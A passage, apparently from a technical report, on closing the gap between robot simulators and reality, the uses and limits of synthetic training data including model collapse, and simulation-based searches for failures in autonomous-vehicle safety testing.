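| Residual model | The simulator leaves out or distorts some physics | Recordings of movements like those in the task | Unreliable outside the recordings |
| Domain randomisation | Some values vary or are impossible to measure | Computing time | Can make policies too cautious |
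| Mixed training | Some real examples exist, but too few | Real demonstrations or labelled images | Real examples are slow to collect |

### Measuring the robot

System identification looks for the physical values θ, such as friction and motor strength, that bring simulated movement closest to recorded movement:

best θ = the value that minimises Σ ‖ s_sim(t; θ) − s_real(t) ‖²

where s is the robot's state at time t and the sum runs over the recording.

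*AdaDexTrack* (2026) applies the replay test described earlier to each joint of a robot arm and hand, using smooth back-and-forth commands. It then adjusts the joint's simulated stiffness and damping until the simulated movements match the real ones. For the objects that the hand will hold, it instead varies mass, friction and bounciness over wide ranges, because a developer can measure one robot thoroughly but not everything it might pick up.

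Errors in motor strength and load can cancel out, so the choice of commands matters. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) describes test movements designed so that each physical value has a distinct effect.

The equipment used to collect data for a motor model can be simple. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) tested several models of a robot's motor on ten seconds of movement that was not in their training data. A model based on torque measurements from a test stand had an average error of 14.2 milliradians, or about 0.8 degrees. A model with three adjustable values, fitted in about a minute and a half to recordings from ordinary joint sensors, had an average error of 8.7 milliradians. The test-stand data came mostly from steady running, while a robot's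 joints constantly speed up and slow down.

The researchers then fitted joint values for a different robot, miniPi, and used them to train a walking policy. In ten runs of seven seconds, the real robot walked an average of 1.64 m and veered 27 degrees off course. A policy trained with the simulator's default values walked 1.12 m and veered 109 degrees. The experiment shows that fitted values work better than the defaults, but it did not compare them with randomisation, which was not used to train either policy.

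### Learning a correction

No stiffness value will make a rigid simulated arm bend. If the simulator lacks the necessary physics, the developer can train a residual model, r, to predict the simulator's error:

predicted next state = f_sim(s, a) + r(s, a)

Here f_sim is the simulator's prediction for state s and action a. The developer runs the real robot, subtracts the simulator's predictions from what happened, and trains r on the differences. Aljalbout and colleagues cite residual models for the air forces on a fast drone and for a soft, air-powered arm. Another version corrects the simulator's input commands instead of its output states.

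Kovalev and colleagues tested that version on their motor. The version's average error was 7.2 milliradians, compared with 7.5 for a neural network that modelled the motor directly, but this difference was small relative to the spread of the errors. Training took 46 minutes instead of two.

Collecting the recordings is the larger burden, because they have to resemble the task. To record a robot running, the developer needs a policy that can already make it run, even if poorly. The correction may also be wrong in states that the recordings never reached, and reinforcement learning can exploit that error as it can any other.

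### Varying the simulation

Domain randomisation needs no recordings. The developer chooses a range for each uncertain value, draws new values for each simulated run, and trains one policy to do well on average:

best policy = the π that maximises E[ J_θ(π) ], with θ drawn from the chosen ranges

where J_θ(π) is the reward that policy π earns in a simulator with values θ. The method became popular after Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) published *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained an object detector only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

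Simulated training data has to vary the factors that will change in use. Jin and colleagues found that robot models trained on unvaried simulated scenes did poorly in the real world. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, and varying all five together gave the best results. This agrees with the LIBERO-Plus tests, in which moving the camera was among the most harmful changes.

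Too much variation in training makes a policy overcautious. Suppose a wheeled robot must always be able to stop within one metre. On a floor with a known friction coefficient of 0.8, it can travel at about 4 metres a second. If training also included floors with a coefficient of 0.4 and the robot cannot detect which floor it is on, it has to keep to 2.8 metres a second everywhere. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such policies behave conservatively even on the intended robot, and that excessive variation can also reduce precision or make the task too hard to learn.

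Too little variation can be worse. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for a humanoid robot using three widths of randomisation, then tested them in a second simulator. The table shows some of the ranges and the policies' typical error in forward speed.

| | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
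|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and body mass, as a multiple of normal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Delay in commands (milliseconds) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Error in speed (metres a second) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The best width will differ for another robot, and the only way to find it is to train and test several policies. The developer should test them on both the expected values and values held out of training, since a policy can do well on one set and badly on the other.

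A policy can be less cautious if it can identify the conditions it is in. Rapid motor adaptation, a method that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, trains a second network to infer conditions such as friction from the robot's recent movements. The wheeled robot could then slow down only on slippery floors, although it would have to drive onto one before it could detect the low friction.

### Dividing the effort

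In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (June 2026) tested how much a developer gains from measuring and how much from randomising. The task was to control a pendulum, and a second simulator with hidden values stood in for a real pendulum. The developer initially guessed that the pendulum had a mass of 1 and a length of 1, but the true values were 2 and 1.5.

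A policy trained on the initial guess scored −771, where scores closer to zero are better. Five measurement runs raised the score to about −420, and ten raised it to −344. Another forty runs added only seven points, so the first ten accounted for about 98 percent of the total improvement. Once any measurements were available, randomising around the estimate never helped, and the widest range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. A policy trained across the whole plausible range of masses and lengths, which included the true values, scored only −749.

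The estimated mass and length were still fairly inaccurate after 50 runs. The policy apparently needed a simulator that moved like the real pendulum, and a wrong mass and a wrong length can together produce the right motion.

This test strongly favours measurement, as Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge. Only two values were unknown, and the simulator could match the target exactly once they were set correctly. Real robots also have gear play, delays and contact forces that the simulator may model inaccurately whatever its settings. The widest randomisation may also have needed longer training. Randomisation did help in a version where the initial guess was further off and no measurements were available.

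A practical approach is to measure the physical parameters that are easy to measure and randomise the rest, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also recommends. Neither step accounts for physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

### Variation that a simulator cannot produce

Cha and colleagues show why randomising a simulator's settings does not prepare a policy for all real-world physics. Changing a simulated robot's mass, friction or motor strength affects its movement in the same way as adding extra torque at the joints. Randomisation therefore prepares the policy for the extra torques that these settings can produce, but a soft floor or a springy joint may produce others.

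Their alternative adds the torques directly. At the start of each simulated run, the program creates a small neural network with random weights, and the network turns the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton metres. Each untrained network simulates an arbitrary but consistent physical error, and the policy has to keep the robot walking despite it. Half of the simulated robots receive no extra torque, so the policy also learns to control normal walking.

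The researchers tested the policies on TOCABI, a real humanoid robot that is 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, policies trained with ordinary randomisation walked about as well as those trained with the random networks. The researchers then fitted heavier feet and extra batteries and had the robot walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, while every policy trained with the random networks crossed the mat.

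The researchers trained only three copies for each method, and they chose both the mat and the ranges of the ordinary randomisation. Even so, the same policies had handled the laboratory floor, so their failure shows that a good result on one real surface did not predict the result on another.

*HuMBLE* (2026) uses recordings of people to teach humanoid robots to move. The walking looked fine in simulation, but the real robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle, because their ankles did not flex enough. The researchers added random bumps to the simulated ground, but started training on a flat floor so that the bumps would not interfere with learning the style of movement.

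### Where transfer has worked

The best-known early successes combined randomisation with other methods. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to control a five-fingered hand, and automatically widened the range of randomised conditions whenever the policy performed well in the current range. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles in 20 percent of attempts. The policy learned only to handle the cube, while a conventional algorithm calculated which faces to turn.

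*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes a racing drone trained in simulation, with residual models of its movement and vision errors built from real flights. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It was still brittle in ways the champions were not, because it could not recover from a crash and its vision depended on the track looking as it had during training.

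In later drone research, randomisation reduced speed. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), by Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, describes a single policy that flew two racing drones of quite different sizes, though slightly more slowly than policies trained for one drone. Among those specialised policies, greater randomisation made flight more reliable but slower, and those trained without it failed to transfer to the real drone at all.

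Robot hands have also improved since OpenAI's cube. For *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), Dong, He and colleagues at ByteDance trained a policy entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered hand as it turned a cube and gripped objects with a chosen force. The real hand has 120 touch sensors on each fingertip but no torque sensors in its joints. The researchers pressed on the fingertips of the real and simulated hands and found that contact force rose in proportion to motor current in reality and to joint torque in simulation. They rescaled current and torque to run from 0 to 1 so that the policy could use the real current in place of the simulated torque. They also randomised the play in the simulated gears and the simulated motors' maximum torque at each speed.

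The real hand averaged 25 consecutive quarter-turns over ten trials, with a range of 8 to 55. Without data from the touch sensors, it averaged 1.1. It averaged 11 when the policy did not receive readings from a sensor in the cube that reported the cube's orientation. When the researchers changed the mathematical form in which the policy received the orientation, the average fell to 2.9, almost as large a drop as the one from removing the touch data.

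The researchers found that the usual training, picking objects off a table, encouraged policies to exploit unrealistic friction with precarious two-finger pinches. They instead turned the simulated hand palm up and dropped objects into it, which led to grasps with the whole hand. The real hand's grip force rose roughly in line with the commanded force, and the hand held some irregular objects that were not in the training data. The researchers give no success rate for grasping, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the cube.

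### Why walking transfers more readily

Dong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of handling objects partly to contact. A hand touches an object at many points at once, and the object may be soft, slippery or both. Most simulators model objects as rigid bodies, which works much better for a hard foot on a hard floor. A policy for handling objects must also combine touch, joint positions and vision, while many walking policies need only joint and balance sensors.

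Walking also involves fewer unknown objects than household tasks do. It depends most on the robot's own body, which the developer can measure before training. A household robot has to handle different cups and cloths in every kitchen.

Walking also tolerates larger errors than manipulation does. A foot that lands a centimetre off target will usually still support the robot, which can correct its balance on the next step, but a plug that is a millimetre off may jam, and pushing harder can damage it. When a robot folds a cloth, one bad movement also changes the cloth's shape, so the next movement starts from a state that the policy may never have been trained on.

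The robot TOCABI fell when the floor was soft, while InsertAnything, the peg policy described earlier, did well on close-fitting parts because it responded to contact forces. Before relying on another robot's success, a buyer should therefore check what surfaces and parts the robot will touch in the particular task and how tight the tolerances are.

Developers can also make a task easier to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues suggest using depth readings instead of colour images, which are harder to simulate realistically. They also suggest moving the robot slowly so that delays and motor errors matter less. A slower robot would get less done in a warehouse, but that may be acceptable in a first deployment.

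### Adding a few real examples

Real examples can correct errors that nobody has identified in the simulator. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues trained robots on both simulated and real demonstrations. Adding the simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38 percent over training on real data alone, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from real ones.

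A simple calculation shows why synthetic data helps most when real data is scarce. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a quantity such as a vehicle's average braking distance. The synthetic estimate is off by b however many simulated runs there are. The real estimate is right on average, but its typical error is e because there are few real runs. The best weighted average of the two has a typical error of

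e·b / √(e² + b²)

If both errors are 5 cm, the combined error is about 3.5 cm, 29 percent less than with real data alone. With four times as many real runs, e falls to 2.5 cm and the combined error to 2.2 cm, so adding the synthetic data reduces the error by only 11 percent. More simulated runs would not reduce the combined error in either case, because b stays the same.

The same pattern appears in robot policies, which are far more complicated than an average. In experiments where robots pushed objects, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that adding simulated data improved real-world performance up to a limit, and that adding real data raised that limit.

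Real failures can also show which synthetic data to make. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots that predict the result of each action, such as whether a pushed object will end up in a box. When a real result differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action. If the simulated result matches the real one, the prediction was at fault and more simulated data can help. If not, the simulator is probably wrong, which the method leaves to other techniques.

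For prediction errors, the program generates many simulated scenes with the same relations between objects as in the failure, and chooses actions for which the model's predictions are least certain. It then trains the model further on the results of those actions. The scenes are deliberately crude, which makes them quick to produce. Huang and colleagues report that the method beat several alternatives in simulated and real tests.

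### Generated images

Developers of image classifiers can ask a generative model for as many labelled pictures as they want. The benefit depends on how fast errors fall as the number of pictures, N, grows. The relation often follows a power law:

error ≈ c · N^(−k)

where c and k are constants for a particular kind of data and model. If k is 0.3, ten times as many pictures will halve the error. If k is 0.15, halving the error takes about a hundred times as many. A slightly worse kind of picture can therefore be a poor substitute even when it is free.

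Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared generated and real images as training data in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. Generated images were only slightly less effective than real ones for models that learn to match pictures with captions. They were much less effective for ordinary classifiers, mainly because the generators could not draw some classes properly, a problem that generating more images of those classes does not fix. Generated images were most useful when real ones were scarce (below about half a million for ImageNet), when the test images differed a lot from the training images, or when they were added to real data.

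Generators have improved since then, so the penalty is probably smaller now. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), by Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, raises a more lasting objection. Generators are trained on collections of real pictures, so a developer could search such a collection for relevant pictures and train on those directly. In every comparison, models trained on retrieved pictures did at least as well as models trained on generated ones. For common subjects, a search is the better first step. A search for pictures of a secret vehicle may find nothing, but a generator trained on the same collection will not have learned much about it either.

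Simulated images from a computer game or 3D program do not have this problem, because someone has built the missing object. In *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter, Vineet and colleagues trained a program to label roads, cars and pedestrians in street scenes. The program did better when trained on video game images and a third of a real training set than when trained on the whole real set alone.

### A military example

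Radar images of military vehicles are also scarce. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset called SAMPLE to test whether simulation can make up for the shortage. It pairs real images of the vehicles with simulated ones computed from detailed 3D models.

In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers only on the simulated images and tested them on the real ones. Differences between the two sets at first caused serious difficulty, but the researchers reached more than 95 percent accuracy by altering the training images, changing the networks' design and combining the predictions of several networks.

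The result shows that a classifier can learn to recognise real vehicles without any real training images. But the simulated images in SAMPLE closely match the real ones, and making them match requires detailed knowledge of the vehicle. An analyst who has only a few photographs of a new missile launcher would have to guess its dimensions and materials. The test also did not include a change like the new sensor and angle in General Simpson's account. The simulated images could include other angles, but someone would have to check the results against real images.

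### Model collapse

Training a generative model on the output of an earlier one creates a different danger, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. In one experiment, a series of language models, each trained on its predecessor's text, turned a passage about church architecture into a list of jackrabbits.

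Chance alone can remove rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the chance that 1,000 samples contain none is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Training on synthetic data can erase rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37 percent chance of not including it. A model that learns the frequencies from such a sample alone will give the event a probability of zero and never produce it, so no later model trained only on that model's output can restore it. If each new model trains only on 1,000 samples from the last one, the chance that the event has disappeared rises to about 84 percent after ten rounds.

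The variety of common events shrinks as well. Suppose a program draws 100 samples from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats the process with samples from the new distribution. This method of fitting underestimates the variance by 1 percent on average with 100 samples, because it measures the spread around the samples' own mean. After 100 rounds, the average share of the original variance that remains is

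0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The median run keeps only about 13 percent of the original variance, less than this average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. Even if the 1 percent bias were corrected, the median run would keep only about 36 percent after 100 rounds.

Both calculations assume that each round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Developers usually keep their real data and add synthetic data to it. For a simple kind of regression, the paper proves that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when each round replaces the data, but stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulates. In round i, the new data makes up only 1/i of the total, so the extra error that it adds is proportional to 1/i². The total can never exceed

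1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model. After 100 rounds of replacement, by contrast, the error would be 100 times that of the first model. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

Research in 2025 narrowed the disagreement. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that replacing the data causes collapse and that accumulating it does not. They also found that performance declined slowly when the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size sample, as a limited computing budget might require. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

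These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a larger training set keeps reducing it. Error can stay bounded but stop falling as the training set grows, as with the braking estimate that relies on a biased simulator. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argued that the most alarming forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all real data.

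A physics simulator does not collapse in this way, because nobody refits it to its own output. A world model could, if developers repeatedly trained it on its own videos without new recordings from real robots. Keeping the original data prevents this collapse but can't supply events missing from that data. If the event with probability 0.001 did not appear in the first 1,000 real samples, it will stay missing through every round of training until the developer records it or builds it in a simulator.

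## Searching for failures with synthetic scenarios

Vehicles rarely record the events that matter most in a safety test. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, March 2023) puts the average US driver's crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles. An equally safe driverless car would have to drive about 53 million miles to have 100 crashes, and a major software update could make that count out of date. Many of these events, such as a child running in front of a car, are also too dangerous to stage. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) calls exhaustive testing in the real world "costly, impractical, and dangerous". Testers therefore build dangerous situations in a simulator and run the system in them.

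### Replaying and altering recorded events

The simplest synthetic scenario is a recorded near miss with something changed. If a car once braked hard for a cyclist, the tester can rerun the recording with new software, then make the cyclist ride faster or start a second earlier. The original event happened, so small variations on it are usually plausible.

However, the other road users in a recording can't react. If the new software brakes sooner than the old software, the recorded car behind will keep to its old path and run into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Testers can replace the recorded vehicles with simulated drivers that respond, but the result then depends on a model of how people drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, notes that 3D reconstructions of a recorded drive also break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original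 route, because the cameras never recorded those views.

Simulated scenarios, like real recordings, can combine conditions in far too many ways to test them all. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each run of an emergency-braking test in a detailed simulator took about 30 seconds. The test varied only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. Other tests vary many more conditions, so testers have to choose which combinations to run.

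### Searching with an optimiser

An optimiser runs a few scenarios, scores how close each came to a failure, and uses the scores to choose the next ones. The score might be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run. A run with a score of half a metre is then more promising than one with a score of five metres, even though neither is a collision. A genetic algorithm, a common type of optimiser, keeps the most dangerous scenarios, combines the parameters of pairs of them, makes small random changes and repeats the process.

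If closeness is all that counts, the optimiser may produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a pedestrian leaping out at the last instant. Adaptive stress testing, which Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford and researchers at NASA developed, looks for the most likely failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

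maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulated world at each step, a is what the surroundings do (a pedestrian's step, say, or an error in a sensor reading), and E is the set of states that count as failures.

The search is a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner controls the surroundings of the system under test. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the search program chooses an action for the surroundings, the simulator carries it out, and the system responds. The simulator then returns the probability of the action and whether a failure has occurred. Likely actions earn more reward than unlikely ones. In the version that *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies to aircraft software, a run that ends without a failure also incurs a penalty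 equal to the distance by which it missed one.

The emphasis on probability changes the kind of failure the search finds. Suppose a pedestrian's movement differs from a steady walk by a normally distributed amount at each step. A path that is off by one standard deviation at ten steps is about 1,800 times as likely as a path that is off by five standard deviations at a single step. The search will therefore select a crash with a hesitant pedestrian over one with a pedestrian who lurches into the road.

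The main paper on the method, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018), searched for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide despite a prototype collision-avoidance system. The method needs no access to a system's internal workings, so a buyer could use it on a supplier's product. A variant finds situations where one system fails and another does not, which can show whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

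A system may have many failures besides the most likely one. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce many different failures from any given starting position of the traffic at a four-way intersection. Variety matters because an optimiser that has found one failure can then produce hundreds of near copies. In the emergency-braking test from *SimFusion*, a search that used a model to predict which scenarios would be dangerous found an average of 164 failures, while a search that ran every scenario in the detailed simulator found 76. But when the researchers grouped all the failures by type, the first search had found 11 percent of the types and the second had found 60 percent.

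### The arithmetic of rare failures

An optimiser can find failures, but the number it finds does not show how often they will happen in use. The direct way to estimate that is to simulate situations at their real frequencies and count the failures. If the system fails with a small probability p in each of N independent runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is

relative error ≈ 1 / √(Np)

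An error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures (Np = 100). If the system fails once in a million runs, the tester needs 100 million runs, which would take one computer about 95 years at 30 seconds each. To be 95 percent confident of an error below 10 percent, the tester would need almost four times as many runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous situations more common in the test than in use, then correcting for the difference:

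failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ F(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ) / R(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation in run i, and F(sᵢ) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Q(sᵢ) is the probability of that situation in use, and R(sᵢ) is its probability in the test. If a situation is 10,000 times as common in the test as in use, a failure in it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight. If the test raises the failure rate from one in a million to 1 percent, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. Multiplying the 1 percent rate by a weight of 1/10,000 gives an estimate of one in a million, with the same typical error of 10 percent. The runs take three and a half days instead of 95 years.

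The correction works only if Q is right. Suppose a car fails in 1 percent of cases where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and never otherwise. The tester simulates only such cases, assumes they occur on one trip in 10,000, and estimates one failure per million trips. If they actually occur on one trip in 1,000, the true rate is one failure per 100,000 trips. More simulated runs would measure the 1 percent more precisely, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of ten. The margin of error would not reveal the mistake, because it covers only the effect of chance.

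A poor choice of R can also make the test miss failures. Suppose the car has a second fault that also causes one failure per million trips, and the test doesn't make it more common. The tester has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it in 10,000 runs, and so will almost certainly report one failure per million trips when the true rate is two.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Choosing R by hand is impractical when many vehicles each make a new decision several times a second, so Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it. In their simulator, the vehicles around the test car usually behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network raises the chance that the most threatening vehicle will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The program divides each move's probability in ordinary traffic by its probability in the simulation, then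 multiplies these ratios to get the weight of the run.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a simpler version of the task, making the test car crash as often as possible, because almost every step of driving is uneventful and contains nothing to learn from. Training succeeded after the researchers removed the uneventful steps, which made up 99.3 percent of the total.

In one experiment, each run was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The test car crashed about once in six million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only about 91,000 in the trained traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. In the ideal case, with one crash in 310 runs and equal weights, about 9,300 runs would have been enough.

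They also drove a real car on two test tracks with virtual vehicles around it, so the tests included real braking and steering. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, compared with more than 20 million on each by the ordinary method.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they have the same average as estimates from their model of ordinary traffic. If drivers cut in more often on a real road than in the model, both methods will underestimate the crash rate. The model also covers only vehicles and road layouts, so the estimates exclude crashes caused by fog or ice.

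### The Waymo World Model

Generative models can produce scenes that were neither recorded in traffic nor created by the simulator's designers. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, far more varied than the recordings from Waymo's own cars. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses.

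Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change how the simulated car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. They can rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users. They can also use a written description to add fog, change the scene to night or create an entirely new one. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado ahead of the car and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

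The evidence for the model's quality comes from Waymo alone. The company describes the results as "hyper-realistic" and says they stay realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route. It also says its driving software covers billions of miles in virtual worlds. The announcement includes videos but no accuracy measurements, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with it.

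Rare scenes are also the hardest to check against real data. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from a sensor, so a real flood may leave a hole in the lidar data where the generated data shows a surface. To test this, Waymo could record a real flood or road closure with both a dashcam and a car's lidar, convert the dashcam video, and compare the generated lidar data with the recorded data. Waymo may have no lidar recordings of a tornado for such a comparison.

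Generated scenes can still reveal faults worth investigating, but passing a test on them is weaker evidence that a system works, because a generated flood may be easier to detect than a real one. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for evaluating such tests, warns that generated scenes may be duplicates, contradict the map, show unrealistic motion or contain other physical errors that world models make. It recommends using a world model to run tests but not to decide whether the system has passed. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also expresses doubt that more realistic scenes will make vehicles more reliable without better evaluation methods.

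### When two simulators disagree

A failure in one simulator may not occur in another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a program that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a bare, straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right, and made the two versions as similar as they could. An optimiser varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

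The researchers counted a safety violation when PeVi did not detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. They then reran all the scenarios from each simulator in the other one.

| Simulator used for the search | Violations found in 400 scenarios | Violations that recurred in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34.1%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (89.8%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. So most of the disagreement came from how the simulators modelled movement, even in such a simple scene.

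The researchers ran no tests on a real road, so the high figure for Pro-SiVIC does not show that it is the more realistic simulator. Only one conclusion about what causes violations held in both simulators. Every scenario in which the car travelled at 72 km/h or more led to a violation. A weakness across a range of speeds is probably a better guide to what needs fixing than any single simulated crash. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators.

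Later researchers built such comparisons into the search itself. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran each scenario in two simulators and gave priority to scenarios in which both produced similar results. They tested three lane-keeping systems and counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in other simulators. About 70 percent of the failures from the two-simulator search were valid, compared with 47 percent from single-simulator searches.

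Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a real test, because the simulators can share an error. For example, if neither includes dirt on the camera lens, both will miss any failures it causes. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone, but those failures occurred on a digital twin, which is itself a simulation.

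Two simulators can agree on most scenarios but rarely agree on which ones cause failures. For *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving program and 62.3 percent for another, mostly because the car passed in both. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7 percent of all the scenarios. When the results differed, the car had usually passed in the simple simulator and failed in the detailed one.

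The researchers used these results to train a classifier that predicts whether the two simulators will agree. Their search ran a scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier predicted agreement, and in the detailed one otherwise. It found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the detailed simulator. However, passes in the simple simulator were unreliable. When the researchers reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed there in the detailed simulator, 20 percent of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16 percent of those for the second driving program failed.

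### When the same test gives different results

Even a single simulator can give different results for the same test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times without changing anything in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used two popular simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with several driving programs, and checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others, for the requirement with the most inconsistent results.

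| Driving program | Simulator | Tests with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in program, lane keeping on an empty road | BeamNG | 1% |
| Pylot | CARLA | 6% |
| Built-in program | CARLA | 16% |
| Transfuser | CARLA | 40% |
| Built-in program, in traffic | BeamNG | 74% |

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied the same problem in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA might give inconsistent results because of bugs and rendering software, among other causes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds that programs running at the same time can cause such differences.

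A test that fails in three runs out of ten may still reveal a real weakness, so it would be a mistake to discard every inconsistent test. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 inconsistent tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In the others, the car behaved erratically or small differences in timing changed the outcome, which can also happen on a real road.

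Repeating each test reveals more failures but takes more time. With Pylot, running 1,000 tests once each revealed 19 failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and running them ten times each revealed 66. At the first rate, 10,000 different tests run once each would have revealed about 190. To find as many failures as possible, it may therefore be better to use the time for new scenarios and repeat only the suspicious ones. However, a tester needs many repetitions before declaring a particular situation safe, because a fault that appears in 5 percent of runs has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs.

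### What an unsuccessful search can miss

A search cannot find failures that its simulator cannot produce. In another *SimFusion* experiment, a slower vehicle cut in front of the test car. Searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 scenarios and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, while searches in the detailed simulator ran 1,920 scenarios and found 772 failures. The simple simulator gave the driving program the exact position of every obstacle, so crashes that began with a missed detection could not happen. A developer with only the simple simulator might have concluded that the car handled such situations without failures.

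A search also cannot find situations outside the ranges its designers chose. Borg and colleagues' optimiser could change how the pedestrian moved, but it could not put the pedestrian in a wheelchair or add a second pedestrian. Generative models widen the range of possible scenarios, but an engineer still has to think of testing a car's response to an elephant, or find a video that contains one.

As described earlier, a long series of runs without a failure can put an upper limit on the risk. The usual calculation assumes that the runs are a random sample of the situations in use, so it doesn't apply to runs chosen by an optimiser. The optimiser may also have stayed in one unpromising part of the range. Testers can check for this by adding a known fault to the system and seeing whether the search finds it.

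### Confirming a failure on a track or on hardware

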